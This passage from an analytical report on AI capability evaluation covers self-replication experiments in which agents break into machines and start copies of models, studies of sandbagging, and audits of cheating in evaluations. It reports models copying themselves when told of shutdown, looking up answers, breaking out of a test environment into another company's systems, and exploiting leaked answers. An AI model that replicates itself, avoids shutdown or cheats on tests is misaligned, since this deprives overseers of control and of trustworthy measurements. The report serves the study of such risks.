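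Air and colleagues make much the same criticism, noting that the agents had direct access to the target. The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* answers "Yes and no" on whether the first paper should cause concern, and points out statistical gaps in it. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 19% to 81% for the Llama agent and 55% to almost 100% for the Qwen agent. The post adds that if weak models can replicate under easy conditions, researchers can compare models of different strengths to learn how the process works.

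The 2025 paper found a correlation of 0.69 across its 32 systems between success at replicating and the average score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models. This is much higher than the near-zero correlations between hacking and persuasion in Shanghai AI Lab's ten models. It suggests that general ability matters a great deal once someone has supplied the machine and the weights. But the 32 systems ranged from under 2 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) to 123 billion, and such a wide range of sizes can itself produce a correlation.

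Pan and colleagues also found that only models with a LiveBench average above 39 replicated, and they describe the ability as emerging at that level. A sharp threshold is hard to establish with ten trials per model. A model that replicates 5% of the time would have about a 60% chance of failing all ten, so some models below the threshold may have been able to replicate occasionally.

### Breaking in and making a copy

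Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, tested cyber offence and replication together in each run. An agent had to break into another machine, then copy a language model onto it and get the copy working. The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Full control of the target | Weights copied | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
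| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

A correlation can make replication look independent of hacking even when hacking is one of its steps. Across the three Claude models, replication rose sharply while hacking scores fell slightly, so the correlation between the first and last columns is −0.99. Yet no model could make a copy without first breaking in. The target was so easy to hack that the test could not register any improvement, and the small decline comes from one run in 36 in which Opus 4.6 never found the target.

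The intermediate stages show where the models failed. Opus 4 located the weights in 35 runs but copied them in only 8. Opus 4.5 usually copied them, but only 6 of the 26 copies it started responded. Opus 4.6 got 29 of 34 to respond. The main obstacle had moved from copying the weights to getting the copies to respond within six months, and then mostly disappeared. OpenAI's models had a similar problem. GPT-5 logged into the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4, released about seven months later, produced one in 33% of runs.

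These results fit AISI's finding that the best models of 2025 struggled with the later stages. They also suggest that the weakness at running copies was short-lived. They do not show whether copies can persist, because Air and colleagues counted a copy as successful as soon as it responded.

Qwen3.6-35B took control of the target more often than Qwen3.6-27B but made fewer working copies. This reversal looks like better evidence for distinct skills, but most of it came from the scaffold, which required the first agent, after breaking in, to launch a second agent to do the copying. Qwen3.6-27B launched one in 27 of the 28 runs where it had control, and Qwen3.6-35B in only 10 of 25. Once launched, the second agent succeeded in 59% of runs for Qwen3.6-27B and 40% for Qwen3.6-35B, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few runs. The Claude models worked as single agents and did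 not need this step.

Given one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B also spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine without human help and started a new copy there.

However, the researchers had prepared all four machines. Each target had one deliberate flaw, no defences and a powerful enough processor, and the agent knew where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would probably be finding machines like these on the open internet that are both reachable and weak enough to attack. The Claude and GPT models also skipped the hardest version of obtaining weights, because they copied Qwen's weights instead of their own, which outsiders cannot access.

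### Replication outside simplified tests

Replication may not require a machine with a powerful processor. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers reported experiments on cheap household devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). They found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. GLM-5.2, a more capable Chinese model, could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests, as could stronger models. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the usual rate.

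In one test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in 4 of 5 trials, as Saxton (2026) recounts in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. The researchers treat the result as an upper bound because the devices had an entry point that required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

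Critics object that the model directing the process did not run on the devices, so the tests do not show self-replication at all, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The objection matters because running a copy on weak hardware is one of the hard parts. Anthropic's researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a replicator might need days to double its numbers, but they warn that it would be difficult to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

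The paper says, in a line Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". None of these experiments shows an agent that pays for its own machines, steals a leading company's weights, and keeps its copies running while people hunt for them. They also don't show that models would try. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication by the end of 2025. Pan and colleagues reported cases of an agent copying itself without an explicit instruction, but they had designed the scenario so that the agent would discover it was about to be shut down.

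### Replication as a composite competence

Air and colleagues note that METR treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. This makes sense for planning defences, because switching off one machine does not stop the copies on others. But the threat need not come from a distinct ability, since replication can require hacking, deception and computer administration together.

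Ratings by risk area can hide this overlap. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for each risk. No model reached the yellow zone for cyber offence, most did for persuasion, and only a few reasoning models did for self-replication. The zones, like OpenAI's thresholds, have no common scale, so different ratings don't necessarily mean different levels of ability. A model that improved at hacking could also move up in both cyber offence and self-replication.

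Under the bottleneck rule, how much hacking skill affects replication depends on which of the four parts is weakest. If a model breaks into machines easily but cannot get copies running, better hacking does not help it replicate, and replication seems unrelated to cyber offence. If it can run copies on any machine it reaches but rarely gets into one, its ability to replicate rises and falls with its hacking skill. The relationship between the two competences can therefore differ between models, even though the steps of replication are the same.

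Replication also depends on hacking more than hacking depends on replication. In Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4 could hack the target but could not replicate reliably. To replicate without hacking, a model must get machines some other way, such as with money, through a human accomplice or, as in the Fudan experiments, from the researchers. OpenAI's definition sets hacking aside, which leaves largely administration, money and persuasion, along with the planning needed to coordinate them.

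If replication requires an ability beyond its component skills, the best candidate is planning. The small models in Zhou and Freeman's tests could do many of the steps separately but struggled to combine them. This ability need not be specific to replication, though. Agents that do well on short hacking challenges also do poorly on long attacks, which suggests a more general difficulty with long tasks.

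Evidence for a distinct replication ability would have to come from a controlled comparison. Researchers could find two models that perform equally well on each component of replication and on other kinds of long tasks, then test both on the full replication task. If one consistently did much better, skill at the components and general planning ability would not explain the difference. RepliBench tests only the components. The Fudan and Palisade experiments test the full task, but they don't compare models matched on other long tasks.

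## How testing methods create or hide uneven results

A model's scores depend on how testers set up and run the test, as well as on what the model can do. This makes it harder for researchers to find two models that are equally good at every component of replication. It also matters for people who argue that dangers arrive one at a time, because they assume that the unevenness is in the models and not in the tests.

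Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do, using prompts, tools, extra training and a computing budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and what it could do if fully elicited. Suppose a model scores 60% on one test and 30% on another. With full elicitation, the distance between the two scores becomes:

new distance = 30 + (gap on the first test − gap on the second test)

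If full elicitation raises scores of 60% and 30% by 20 points each, they become 80% and 50%, and the difference between them stays the same. Full elicitation flattens the profile only if it raises the lower score more, but not so much that the lower score ends up at least as far ahead as it was behind. If it raises the higher score more, the profile becomes more jagged.

A gap can have several causes. The model may have a weak scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. It may use up its computing budget before it finishes, or refuse the task. The prompt may suit some models better than others, as the instruction to use facts did in the persuasion experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

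### Refusals on biology tests

OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to help decide whether a model has reached its High threshold in biology. For each test it sets an indicative threshold based on how well human experts did. GPT-6 Astra's results depend on how OpenAI counts refusals:

| Test | Raw score | Score if refusals count as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
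| Errors in published protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Astra passes two tests on its raw scores and three on its adjusted scores, which count refusals as successes. The third is the tacit knowledge test, 60 multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn only through hands-on work or from others in the field. Astra's raw score on this test is 17 points below the threshold, its largest shortfall, but its adjusted score is 10 points above, so refusals alone created this dip in the profile. On adjusted scores, Astra fails only the test on published protocols.

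The adjusted score is an upper bound because it counts every refusal as a correct answer. On the tacit knowledge test, the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions. Astra would have needed to answer 10 of those 16 correctly to reach the threshold. Guessing among the four choices would have added about 4 correct answers, bringing its score to 70%. If Astra had done as well on the refused questions as on the other 44, it would have scored 86%.

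SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, makes the last of these assumptions when it leaves refused questions out of its scores. This works if the refused questions are about as difficult as the rest. But models learn to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those may also be the hardest.

Counting refusals as successes can also create a false improvement from one model to the next, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of its reported scores mostly to safety training.

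Testing a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, makes these assumptions unnecessary. On OpenAI's tests of biological design, the helpful-only version of Astra scored about the same as the ordinary version, so refusals probably explain little of the ordinary version's low scores.

### Better scaffolds for a hacking test

InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking challenges at high-school level, is an example of a weak scaffold hiding ability. GPT-4 solved 40% of the challenges in the original study. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 29% of a slightly smaller set. In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade reported a score of 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, after excluding 15 challenges, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available.

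Palisade also used newer models, so the scaffold does not explain the whole increase. The results for GPT-4o alone show the scaffold's effect more clearly. In a scaffold like the original one, GPT-4o could take ten actions and see only its last five commands, with shortened results. It solved 30% of the challenges with one attempt at each and 50% with ten attempts. With its full history, more tools and a prompt to write down its reasoning before each action, it solved 83%. Palisade reached 95% by allowing more actions, allowing five attempts, and having a stronger model, o1-preview, write a plan partway through.

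The smaller GPT-4o-mini still solved 83% when Palisade used it in place of GPT-4o in this final scaffold. That is far above GPT-4o's score in the basic scaffold, so the scaffold, including its planning help and extra attempts, mattered more than the choice between these two models. In the basic scaffold, GPT-4o had also scored well below the older GPT-4, which solved 47% in one attempt.

The improvement was uneven across types of challenge:

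| Category | Original study | Palisade |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20 of 33 (61%) | 29 of 29 (100%) |
| Forensics | 7 of 15 (47%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Reverse engineering | 7 of 27 (26%) | 25 of 26 (96%) |
| Cryptography | 4 of 19 (21%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |

The gap between the best and worst of these categories fell from 40 points to 17. The test's ceiling explains some of that drop, but not why cryptography, which had started far behind forensics, caught up. Palisade had installed a program made for cryptography challenges, so the original weakness in cryptography may have been partly due to a missing tool.

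Better elicitation can also change which area looks stronger without making the profile more even. Turtayev and colleagues cite work by Project Zero, a security team at Google, on two types of task from a Meta benchmark. A better agent design raised the score on one from 5% to 100% and on the other from 24% to 76%. The weaker area became the stronger one, and the gap grew from 19 points to 24.

### Computing budgets

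Many evaluations stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, which keeps costs down but can hide a lot of ability on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with results from Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An average run at the larger budget cost about $10. On AISI's cyber ranges, a tenfold increase to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no sign of a plateau.

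A fixed token budget also makes models look worse at long tasks than they are. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. A cap therefore allows a full attempt at short tasks but cuts off the longest ones. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Part of the difference between models' results on short challenges and long attacks may be due to the budget rather than weak planning.

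Growth rates also depend on the token budget. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the best models' time horizon for cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. AISI's earlier estimate, that the cyber horizon doubles every 4.7 months, used the lower cap because without it models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A small difference between the doubling times for cyber and software tasks could therefore come from the token budgets.

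Larger budgets help much less on some other tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks outside cyber offence. They compared the scores at the budgets evaluators typically use with those at much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
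|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The typical budget for SWE-Bench Pro is 1,000 times that for HealthBench, so a profile built from published scores compares results obtained under very different limits. Raising the budgets increased the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from about 30% to 42% but left the SWE-Bench Pro score at about 67%. This narrowed the gap between them by nearly a third. The gains varied widely between models, though, and the FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems.

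HealthBench is the clearest exception, because a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. Yet the share of good answers rose by 14 points when McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and counted the best submission. The size of the elicitation gap therefore depends on the method as well as the subject. Feedback also mattered, since resubmitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they were not.

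AISI suggests that more computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This would help hacking more than persuasion, where success is harder to check. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing the best of several replies barely made commercial models more persuasive. More computing power may therefore widen the gap between the two abilities.

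When AISI compared generations of models task by task, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. Some of this unevenness is probably luck, because the models had only a few attempts at each task.

### Elicitation by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on material from one domain, can bring out more capability than prompts and tools do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used it to assess what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyber offence.

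The biology training made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored zero on one set of free-response questions because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The cyber training made little difference. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and the model still failed every cyber range unless it had hints.

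Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser, neither of which helped much with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks. Even the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Full elicitation would have made this model's profile more jagged in one respect, because it raised performance much more in biology than in hacking.

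Most of the model's cyber failures came from its general weaknesses as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. These weaknesses would also limit long persuasion campaigns and replication. But these results come from one 2025 model, and the training set contained only 264 challenges.

Repeated attempts could raise the score without removing those weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private while looking for flaws in published code, but would risk detection by making them against a live system.

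Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, in which case the higher score overstates what the original model could do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes counting training as elicitation only if it makes the model more reliable at behaviour it could already produce, and as capability creation if it expands the range of behaviour the model can produce. The distinction matters less for an open model, because an attacker can do the same training, but it matters a lot for judging whether two abilities were present before the training.

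Fine-tuning may also fail to recover an ability the model already has. Researchers can test this by deliberately hiding an ability, for example by training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports recovering abilities from such models through training, but warns that this may be easier than recovering them from models that underperform for other reasons.

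Later results were less encouraging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several elicitation methods on altered versions of Mistral, an open model. On one password-locked version, fine-tuning reached only 28% or 39% accuracy, depending on the type of fine-tuning, while putting five worked examples in the prompt reached 58%. On a version altered by circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing, fine-tuning did better than the five examples, reaching 55% or 58% compared with 27%. A low score after one kind of elicitation is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing.

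### Cheating and leaked answers

Some testing errors make scores too high. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, July 2026) examined how often models broke the rules of AISI's cyber tests or went outside their scope. The models looked up solutions online, attacked systems that were not targets and probed the evaluation software for answers. Each of the five models cheated in some of its 475 runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

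These rates count attempts to cheat and may be too low, because the automated monitor could miss some. AISI checks transcripts by hand before publishing scores and believes no undetected cheating has inflated them. Without these checks, a difference in how often two models cheat could look like a difference in ability. AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of cheating, which it thinks depends largely on how developers train their models.

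When a test has few long tasks, the way it scores cheating can greatly change the result. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

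Cheating also affects some tests more than others. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched old transcripts for runs that succeeded by cheating. They found cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 4.8% on a test of exploiting known flaws. On the second test, some models crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw.

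Cheating on a test can be evidence of a dangerous ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how models in an OpenAI cyber test escaped their isolated environment in July 2026. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Their test scores were invalid, but the break-in required real hacking skill. If models used the same skill to steal answers to a biology test, their biology scores would rise with their hacking ability, and the two abilities would look more closely related than they are.

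A test can also reveal part of its answer. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has retired, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but the model was not supposed to know that. Some intermediate versions of Astra inferred it from a label in the test environment that contained "single_true". Knowing this, a model could pick one protein at random and be right 20% of the time, compared with OpenAI's former threshold of 30%.

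The released version of Astra and a helpful-only version nevertheless both scored 0%. Random choice would give 20%, so the score may reflect how Astra presented its answers more than its knowledge of proteins. The same test could have overstated one model's ability and understated another's.

Training data can leak answers too. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then got full marks by using a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore warns that Astra's perfect score on the benchmark may be inflated. Palisade found a milder sign of the same problem in InterCode-CTF. When it told an agent to submit answers without solving the challenges, the agent got nine right, although most were probably easy.

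Preventing cheating can conflict with full elicitation. AISI has normally allowed internet access in its cyber tests to measure a model's maximum ability, but this access also lets the model search for published solutions.

### A fair comparison across domains

Full elicitation would probably remove some weak spots in a model's capability profile and make others more pronounced. Better elicitation raised scores more where they were low in the InterCode-CTF categories and on Humanity's Last Exam, but larger budgets barely raised medical scores, and fine-tuning helped gpt-oss much more in biology than in hacking. None of these studies fully elicited the same model at hacking, persuasion and replication, so we don't know how one model's full abilities in those three areas compare.

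A study of all three domains should start with a helpful-only model and give specialists in each domain the same amount of time to improve the prompts, tools and training. It should then test the results on tasks the specialists haven't seen. If engineers spend months improving a hacking scaffold and an afternoon writing a persuasion prompt, the model will look better at hacking partly because of the extra work. Reviewers should also check the transcripts for cheating and report the scores with and without the affected runs.

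Researchers should publish each score as a curve over a range of token budgets and compare model generations at matched budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. Matching budgets makes less sense across domains, because a nine-minute conversation and a network attack use tokens very differently. It would be fairer to raise the budget in each domain until the score stops improving. A score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A low score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a real weakness, especially if it stays low with a different scaffold.

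Such curves are much easier to produce for hacking than for persuasion. Even at 50 million tokens, AISI paid less than $60 for its most expensive hacking run. For persuasion, each point on the curve would require a new experiment with hundreds or thousands of people. Unless researchers run those experiments, they will know much more about the limits of models' hacking ability than about the limits of their persuasion.

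## The general factor in benchmark scores

If one core ability underlies many tasks, models that do well on one test should tend to do well on others. This is expensive to check for persuasion, but researchers have run hundreds of models on ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science and found a strong pattern of this kind. A single number for each model accounts for half or more of the variation in scores. Statisticians call whatever underlies such a number a general factor. It is much less clear what causes the factor, or whether skill at hacking, persuasion and replication rises with it.

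### How correlated tests produce one large component

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks, using only pairs with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as its rank on a second mathematics test.

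Seventeen benchmarks make 136 pairs, too many to take in at once, so researchers condense them with principal component analysis. They first rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. They then find the first component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread. The second component is the weighted sum with the largest spread among those uncorrelated with the first.

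Suppose that k tests all correlate with one another at r, and that r is positive. The first component then gives every test the same weight, 1/√k, and its variance is 1 + (k − 1)r. The k tests have a total variance of k, so the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.73, the first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.73) / 10, or about 76%, of the variance in scores. Each of the other nine components explains less than 3%. If the tests were uncorrelated, each of the ten components would explain 10%.

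In this example, the 76% figure only restates the correlation of 0.73 and adds no evidence about the cause. A model's score on a single test can also differ from what its general ability would predict. If hacking were one of the ten tests and scores followed a bell curve, about three in ten models of average general ability would still score more than half a standard deviation above or below the average on hacking.

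### One factor, three factors or eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together these factors explained 82% of the variance, and they concluded that the models' capabilities are "not monolithic".

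Yet the same scores contain a large general component. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, an unweighted sum of the 27 rescaled scores accounts for about 58% of the variance, and the first principal component must account for at least as much. The three factors also correlate with each other, comprehension with reasoning at 0.51, comprehension with language modelling at 0.43, and reasoning with language modelling at 0.22.

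One factor and three factors can both fairly describe the same scores. A navigator can give the same position for a ship in miles north and east of the port or in miles north-east and south-east. Factor analysts can likewise rotate their axes, and their choice affects what the factors seem to mean.

The details are also uncertain because the sample had only 29 models. Burnell and colleagues describe the fit of their factor model as somewhat poor, although a second method, better suited to small samples, also gave three factors. In a side result relevant to separability, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). Those models differed in other ways too, so the correlations only suggest that the training helped one ability and harmed the other.

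Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. They kept each factor that explained more variance than a single task would, and required the factors to explain 85% of the variance in total. They say that eight is not the uniquely correct number. Their method also defines the factors as uncorrelated, so it would split an ability that helped with everything among the eight instead of showing it as a link between them, and finding eight factors this way is not evidence against a general one.

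The groupings are more useful than the number. Two question-answering tests, one on graduate-level science and one on trivia, fell under different factors. A test of summaries and a test of symbolic arithmetic fell under the same factor, and Maimon and colleagues attribute this to the exactness both require. Sorting the tests by topic would not have revealed these groupings. "Cyber offence" and "persuasion" are also topics, so the tasks that evaluators file under each may not fall under the same factor.

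Newer models show a similar general component. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variance, and its main weights are all positive and similar in size. The second component is barely larger than one that random data would produce. It has positive weights on agentic tasks and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, while the five that score lowest are all OpenAI's.

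*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the largest general component. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but most models lacked scores on many of the benchmarks. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. For those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance. For comparison, Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

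Krakauer notes that when people take a set of mental tests, the first component usually explains only 40 to 60% of the variance. The larger share for the 19 language models does not show that they are more unified than people, because the models ranged from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the first models that reason at length before answering. A sample of people ranging from toddlers to adults would also produce an unusually large first component.

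Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four of the benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

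The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64%. Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise when developers started training them to reason at length, but accepts that four models are too few to confirm this. With four models, even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance. Test ceilings could also explain part of the fall, because when most models get nearly full marks, the remaining differences are largely luck and correlations weaken. When Krakauer pooled all 22 models with complete scores on the four tests, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variance.

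Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, which Krakauer reads as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Most of this pattern is arithmetic, because the five tests have almost equal weights and each model's five residuals must therefore add up to roughly zero. A model that is above expectation on one test has to be below it on others. Whatever the abilities behind the scores, this makes the average correlation about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

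The more informative pairs stayed positive, with competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlating at 0.59 and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53. These correlations may reflect two narrower abilities, hard reasoning and reliably carrying out procedures, but both lie within the 10% of the variance that the general component does not explain.

### Profiles with the same shape

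Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, looked for common structure in a different way. They had two language models rate how heavily each of about 19,500 test questions draws on abilities such as memory, planning and social understanding. They then estimated an AI system's level in eight broad abilities from the questions it got right and wrong.

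The six systems tested, three from Google and three from OpenAI, had very similar profiles. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were generally the strongest abilities. Planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects were generally the weakest. The systems differed mainly in overall level, with two Gemini 3 models above the other four.

A single ability with fixed offsets, like the one in the earlier two-test example, would produce profiles that share a shape but differ in height. Two companies training similar networks on similar text would also produce such profiles. The rating method may also contribute to the shape. Prunty and colleagues caution that the same rating on two abilities does not mean the same absolute difficulty. If the scale for planning is stricter, every system will seem weak at planning.

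The Gemini 3 models also improved on the others unevenly. They gained most in planning and in a group of abilities for combining information and directing attention toward a goal, while knowledge and language hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning, and the next best system scored 2.37. If weak planning is what limits the dangerous competences, a gain like this could raise all of them while barely changing scores on knowledge tests. But Prunty and colleagues measured planning with benchmark questions and did not test whether the gain carries over to agents.

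### Release date and size as hidden causes

Children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more schooling. Release date can have the same effect as age. Suppose that a model's hacking and persuasion scores are:

hacking = d + a

persuasion = d + b

Here d is the progress that all developers have made by the release date, and a and b are strengths peculiar to the model, unrelated to each other and to the date. If d has a variance of 9 and a and b each have a variance of 1, the correlation between hacking and persuasion is:

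9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

Among models released on the same day, d is constant and the correlation is 0. The first component of five tests built this way would explain 92% of the variance, slightly more than Krakauer found, even though a model's particular strength in one ability would not predict its particular strength in another.

The correlation also depends on the range of dates in the sample. If the dates were spread a third as widely, d would have a variance of 1 and the correlation would fall to 0.5. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. One reading benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other tests. Differences in date range probably explain part of the gap between the 50% in Epoch AI's analysis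 and the 90% in Krakauer's.

To remove the effect of release date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the deviations from it. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks. After it was removed, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71. Steady progress over time therefore explains part of the general factor, but far from all of it.

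Model size is a second hidden cause, since companies often release large and small models in the same month. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kearns (2025) argues that the capabilities extracted by factor analysis are often stand-ins for size. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. People who use a benchmark want to know about an ability such as mathematical reasoning, and they can usually learn a model's size without statistics.

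Kearns built an alternative statistical model in which size affects several abilities, which in turn affect the scores, with some measurement error. When it was fitted to results from a large public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared. It also fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after allowing for complexity, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an approach based on size trends. Burnell and colleagues' data also suggest that size affects several abilities, because all three of their factors rise with model size, with correlations of 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling.

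This weakens the case for a shared core but doesn't refute it. Larger models may do better on every test because they reason better. If so, removing the effect of size also removes the effect of reasoning, and the general factor vanishes even though the core is real. Correcting for release date has the same problem. These corrections show how much of the factor is associated with size and release date, but not what larger and newer models have gained.

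Which correlation matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether next year's models will be better at both hacking and persuasion can use the overall 0.9, as long as progress continues on both. A developer whose new model is unusually good at hacking for its date needs the correlation among models of the same date. In the example, a model that is two points better at hacking than its contemporaries should be expected to be just as persuasive as they are, whereas an analyst who ignored dates would expect it to be 1.8 points more persuasive.

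### One ability, many small skills or skills that help each other

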